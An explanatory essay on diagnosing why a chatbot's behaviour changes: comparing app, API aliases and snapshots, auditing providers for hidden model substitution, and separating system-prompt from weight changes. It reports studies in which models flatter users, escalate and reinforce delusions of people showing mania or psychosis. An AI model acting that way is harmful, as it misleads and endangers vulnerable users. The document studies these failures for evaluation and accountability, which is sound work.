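Suppose a user says of their chatbot, "It has been colder since Tuesday." The quickest check is to look at the model label on recent replies and the company's release notes. If the label hasn't changed but a note dated Tuesday lists "improved response style", a real change is more likely, but the user still can't tell which layer changed.

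Next, the user opens a new chat with memory off and sends a message that got a warm reply last week. The reply is cold, so the old conversation and the stored memories aren't enough to explain the change. If the reply had been warm, the user would have needed a second new chat, with memory on, to tell which of the two was responsible. A cold reply there would point to a stored note, and a warm one to something in the old conversation, such as drift or an inserted reminder.

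The user also regenerates the reply a few times to rule out an unlucky draw, and it stays cold.

The user then compares the replies to a neutral message, such as a request for a lentil soup recipe, and an emotional one. If only the reply to the emotional message were colder than last week, the router or a classifier would be a likely cause. Both replies are colder, which better fits new weights or a new system prompt. Those two changes look much the same from inside the app, so the user can't narrow the cause much further.

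Asking the chatbot which model it is hardly helps, as OpenAI's help page warned. A model's training text may contain little about its own name, and if the system prompt supplies a name, the model may repeat it. Suppose the advertised model gives the advertised name 95 percent of the time, and a substitute gives it 90 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, hearing that name raises the probability that the chatbot is running the advertised model only from 50 to 51 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)).

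A change in a model's statements about itself can be a useful clue even if the statements are wrong, as was the shifting knowledge cutoff that Claude Sonnet 5 gave in Vasilyev's daily tests.

### A researcher's diagnosis

A researcher who had been monitoring the same chatbot could learn more. Suppose that before Tuesday she ran a fixed set of prompts through both the app and the API and saved the replies. Her API calls use the alias for the app's model and include the system prompt that the company published last month. Each set of saved replies averaged 70 on a 100-point warmth scale.

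She repeats the test on Thursday. The API average is 60 and the app average is 40. She also calls an older dated snapshot with the same published prompt, and it still scores 70, so her grader probably hasn't become stricter.

The most likely reading is that the alias now points to new weights, which are colder, and that something else in the app lowers the score further. It could be a new system prompt that the company hasn't published yet. Her three sources would have suggested something else if the scores had come out differently:

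| App | API alias | Dated snapshot | Best suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder | Colder | Unchanged | New weights behind the alias |
| Colder | Unchanged | Unchanged | System prompt, router or another part of the app |
| Colder | Colder | Colder | Sampling code, or a classifier that also covers the API |

She can look for a router or classifier by sending the app pairs of prompts that make the same request but differ in one feature, such as a sentence about grief. This is a larger version of the comparison that suggested ChatGPT's safety router reacted to affection. If only the replies to prompts about grief have become colder, a general instruction to be brief is unlikely to be the cause.

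### The same model in the app and the API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that the API can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves in the app. The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant in both in early October 2025. For the API tests, it used aliases that OpenAI provides for researchers who want to test the versions in ChatGPT.

The study used 14 opening messages, mostly about conspiracies or signs of mania and psychosis. In one, the user had slept two hours and believed the building's elevators were responding to their thoughts. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns. Testing two models in two places produced 56 conversations. For the app, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand, using new paid accounts and temporary chats.

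Two research assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several in one reply. "Negative" here therefore means encouraging the user too much, not being cold.

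| | Negative score per reply (standard error) | Positive score per reply (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o was nearly twice as negative in the API as in the app. The gap of 5.30 points is about 2.7 times its standard error (√(1.48² + 1.33²) = 1.99), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The API version almost never suggested outside help, and the app version did so about 40 times as often.

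GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction. It was 0.31 points more negative in the app, which is well within the margin of error. Its positive score was 1.83 points lower in the app, a difference that falls a little short of the usual threshold for significance.

Someone who tested only the API would have overestimated how much OpenAI's chatbot app improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The negative score fell by 85 percent in the API and 69 percent in the app. The positive score rose from almost nothing to 5.05 in the API, but in the app the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

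The study used few conversations, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. The two graders agreed only moderately on individual replies (a correlation of 0.52 on the combined positive and negative scores). The assistants pasting messages into ChatGPT could presumably see which model they had selected. But GPT-5 also graded the replies, and its scores showed the same pattern, so the main results don't depend on one person's judgement.

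### Why did GPT-4o behave better in the app?

Kirgis and colleagues list possible causes including system prompts, safety filters, compressed weights and routing. OpenAI was rerouting some sensitive messages from GPT-4o to other models at the time, so app replies attributed to GPT-4o may have come from GPT-5.

By a rough calculation, GPT-5 would have had to write about half of the replies (5.30 / 10.44) to bring the average down to 7.40. This assumes that GPT-4o's own replies scored 12.70 in the app, as they did in the API, and that rerouted replies scored 2.26. The positive scores imply a share of about 72 percent, but with samples this small, the two estimates don't clearly conflict. Half is a large share, but the conversations were chosen to be worrying.

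The results by subject partly support the routing explanation. In the app, GPT-4o's positive score exceeded its negative score in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. A router that screens for distress would produce that sort of difference. But the API version of GPT-4o did worse than the app version across the categories of opening message, including those with no obvious distress.

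The timing is harder to reconcile with routing. At the start of a conversation, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more in the API than in the app, but after turn 15 the app version was about as bad. A router that reacts to distress should intervene more as the user gets worse. An app system prompt that loses influence as the conversation grows would better explain the shrinking gap, and models in other experiments have similarly lost personas they were told to adopt. However, one research assistant described an app conversation in which GPT-4o calmed the user for several turns, then "suddenly" began to escalate around turn 7. That looks more like a switch between models, though it is only one conversation.

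Both layers may have contributed. A record of which model wrote each reply in the app would have tested the routing explanation directly.

### An alias that reversed in two months

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with those of SpiralBench, the benchmark whose method they had adopted. Its creator, Samuel Paech, had tested the same aliases in mid-August 2025. On the same 14 openings, with GPT-5 as the grader, the GPT-5 alias had shown roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor.

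GPT-4o's alias, which serves as a control, scored about the same in both months. If the simulated user had become less provocative or the grader more lenient, GPT-4o's scores should have changed too. ChatGPT's router can't explain the reversal either, because there is no sign that it handles API requests. The best remaining explanation is a change in the weights behind the GPT-5 alias.

OpenAI's 3 October update on handling distress matches the dates and the subject, and the alias was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, the 3 October version handled signs of psychosis and mania far better than the 15 August version.

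Still, the link is an inference. In its note, OpenAI announced a rollout to ChatGPT users and didn't mention the API. An unannounced update in September could have caused the reversal instead. If the two versions were still available, running the 14 openings on both would answer the question. A gradual rollout might explain why GPT-5 had a higher positive score in the API than in the app, if the alias pointed to the new version before all ChatGPT accounts had it.

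Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" when the deployed model can change so quickly. This is a fair complaint about an alias whose earlier versions outsiders can no longer call, but it is too strong as a general conclusion, because GPT-4o's alias barely changed over the same period.

### Another model, or the same one with different settings?

Many developers access models through independent providers, who may save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. An auditor can't identify these substitutions with a test that looks for any change in the output, because the advertised model's output can also change with different sampling settings or a different prompt.

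Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, make use of the fact that a change of settings usually affects all replies, while occasional substitution affects only some. Their method needs a local copy of the advertised model, which calculates how surprising each reply is:

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability under the local model at temperature T. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's probabilities at that point. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, each with a variance of 1, and sₜ exceeds Hₜ by 0.3 on average. The top of the fraction is 30 and the bottom is 10, so z is 3.

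The auditor sends 200 different prompts and scores the replies. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, most of the scores will be too high. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, which removes much of this shared shift, and then counts the replies that still score above 3.

Replies from the advertised model sometimes score that high too, so the auditor needs a threshold for how many to accept. Mei and colleagues ran the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the number of high-scoring replies that an audit would exceed only 5 percent of the time, and they used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For long replies from Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, the threshold was 5, so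 six or more high-scoring replies out of 200 would raise an alarm.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 ordinary providers of two open models. When another model answered 10 percent of the requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. Two older tests, the rank-based one and model equality testing, detected essentially none of the main 10 percent substitutions on short replies after Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest configurations.

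The chance of detection depended heavily on how closely the substitute resembled the advertised model:

| Model answering 10% of requests for Qwen3.8 27B | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

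The last two rows are discouraging for anyone studying personality, who would want to detect exactly this kind of switch between consecutive releases. On long replies, the test almost never detected the previous release from the developer's platform, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

The test also handles system prompts less well than sampling settings. A provider that openly added its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones, though there was no evidence that it had substituted a model. A new prompt strong enough to change a chatbot's manner could therefore be mistaken for a new model. A provider that passes may still have changed its temperature or added a mild prompt, because the test is designed to tolerate both. Outsiders can't use the test on ChatGPT's or Claude's main models because they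 would need the weights.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect service with the official API. They ask both to do simple things, such as choose a number, letter or colour, and measure how often each answer appears. Models differ in which answers they give most often. Five questions asked 50 times each were enough to distinguish almost every pair among 16 models.

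But changing the configuration could also change the model's favourites. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time Miao and colleagues gave it a persona, a long context or another major instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. The researchers say a failed test can't distinguish a substitute model from other changes to the service.

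Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model is the substitute. In simulations with ten answers per question, they picked the right one 99.9 percent of the time. Their method assumes that some other model wrote all the answers and picks the candidate that fits best, so it will still pick a substitute even if the true cause is a new system prompt.

### The developer's diagnosis

An engineer at the company can look up which models answered on a given day and which parts of the system changed. The first useful step is often to find a product that didn't get worse. Anthropic says that when users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers running the models were unaffected. That narrowed the search to the product built around them.

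To find the cause of the colder replies, the engineer can replay last week's messages through the new system, then restore the old parts one at a time. If restoring the old prompt brings back the warmth, she can remove the new prompt's lines one by one. Replays work best for the first reply in a conversation. The user's later messages responded to the old chatbot's replies, so sending them to the new one can produce an exchange that doesn't make sense.

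Rolling back a model can fix a problem and also test, on live traffic, whether the new snapshot caused it. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of its o4-mini model intended to improve the length of replies. Less than a week later, automated monitoring found that more of the content was being flagged, and the company began restoring the previous snapshot, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If the flags then fell, that would be good evidence that the new snapshot was responsible, though not an explanation of why a change meant to affect length had affected content.

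A gradual rollout allows a better comparison than a sudden switch. If a randomly chosen half of users get a new prompt on Tuesday, both groups experience the same news and outages, so the prompt is the main difference between them. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to roll out riskier prompt changes gradually. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version, since employees who test a different build may never see the problems users have.

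### When two changes act together

The engineer finds that the company released new weights and a new system prompt on the same day. She tests all four combinations and gets these average warmth scores:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 70 | 65 |
| New weights | 60 | 40 |

The new weights alone lower warmth by 10 points and the new prompt alone by 5. Together they should cost 15 points if their effects simply add up, but the actual fall is 30. The remaining 15 points, half the total, come from the interaction between the two changes:

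40 − 60 − 65 + 70 = −15

This could happen if the new prompt calls for short replies and the new model shortens them by cutting sympathy first, while the old model would have cut background information.

With an interaction this large, rolling back one layer gives a misleading estimate of how much of the drop that layer caused. Restoring the old prompt raises the score from 40 to 60, so the prompt seems responsible for 20 of the 30 lost points. Restoring the old weights instead raises it to 65, so the weights seem responsible for 25. Together, these estimates account for 45 points, more than the chatbot lost.

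One way to divide the drop between the two changes is to average each one's effect over the two possible orders. Changing the weights lowers the score by 10 points if it happens first and 25 if it happens second, an average of 17.5. Changing the prompt lowers it by 5 or 20, an average of 12.5. These shares add up to the full 30. But splitting the interaction equally is only a convention, and the engineer can't tell from the shares which change to undo.

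Changes to real chatbots have shown signs of interacting. Anthropic said that its length limit for Claude Code harmed coding when combined with other prompt changes, and each part of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, though. Five layers with an old and a new version each have 32 combinations (2⁵), so at about 350 replies per combination, there are 11,200 replies to grade.

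The researcher outside the company has measured three of the four scores. She got 70 from the old snapshot, 60 from the alias with the old prompt and 40 from the app. She can attribute 10 points to the new weights alone, but can't tell how much of the other 20 comes from the new prompt alone and how much from its interaction with the new weights. If the company published its new prompt, she could try it with the old snapshot and get the fourth score, 65.

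### What disclosure would make possible

Outsiders could trace many more changes to a particular layer if companies published dated system prompts, kept old chat models available as snapshots and said which layer each update affected. OpenAI did the last of these in a note dated 22 January 2026, which said that GPT-5.2 Instant's default manner would become more conversational. The note's heading, "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", shows that the change was to the system prompt.

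Nineteen days later OpenAI updated the same model again. It promised a more measured tone but didn't explain in its note what it had changed to produce it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), Sam Altman called it "not a huge change". The update also reached the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt normally doesn't apply, so OpenAI probably changed the weights. But a user who compared replies from early January and late February would have seen the effects of both changes, plus any interaction between them.

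Different versions of a model can also share a name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, its Codex and Work products kept the July version under the same name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The company distinguished the two by month in its safety documentation. Anyone who compared "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and Codex without knowing this could have attributed a difference caused by the weights to the system prompt.

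Even the meaning of an alias can change. In June 2026, OpenAI described chat-latest as pointing to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. By October, it described chat-latest as the latest model available to paying users. OpenAI dated both entries, which helps a researcher who finds a sudden change on one of those days, but it didn't explain how the new snapshot differs from the old one.

A record attached to each reply would be even more useful. It could give the exact model version, the system prompt version, and whether a router or classifier intervened. Kirgis and colleagues also want companies to offer an API that reproduces the app as closely as possible, and point out that researchers can't test ChatGPT's safety router at scale without one.

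Companies have reasons to withhold some of this. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard. Other likely reasons are less well documented. Competitors could copy a carefully written prompt, old models take up chips that a company could use for new ones, and users who know they are in an experiment may rate replies differently. A company that combined a dozen small changes may not know the cause either.

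These are decent reasons for keeping a classifier's threshold or a prompt's exact wording private, but much weaker reasons for hiding when a change was made or which layer it affected. A version number would show that a prompt had changed without revealing any of its text.
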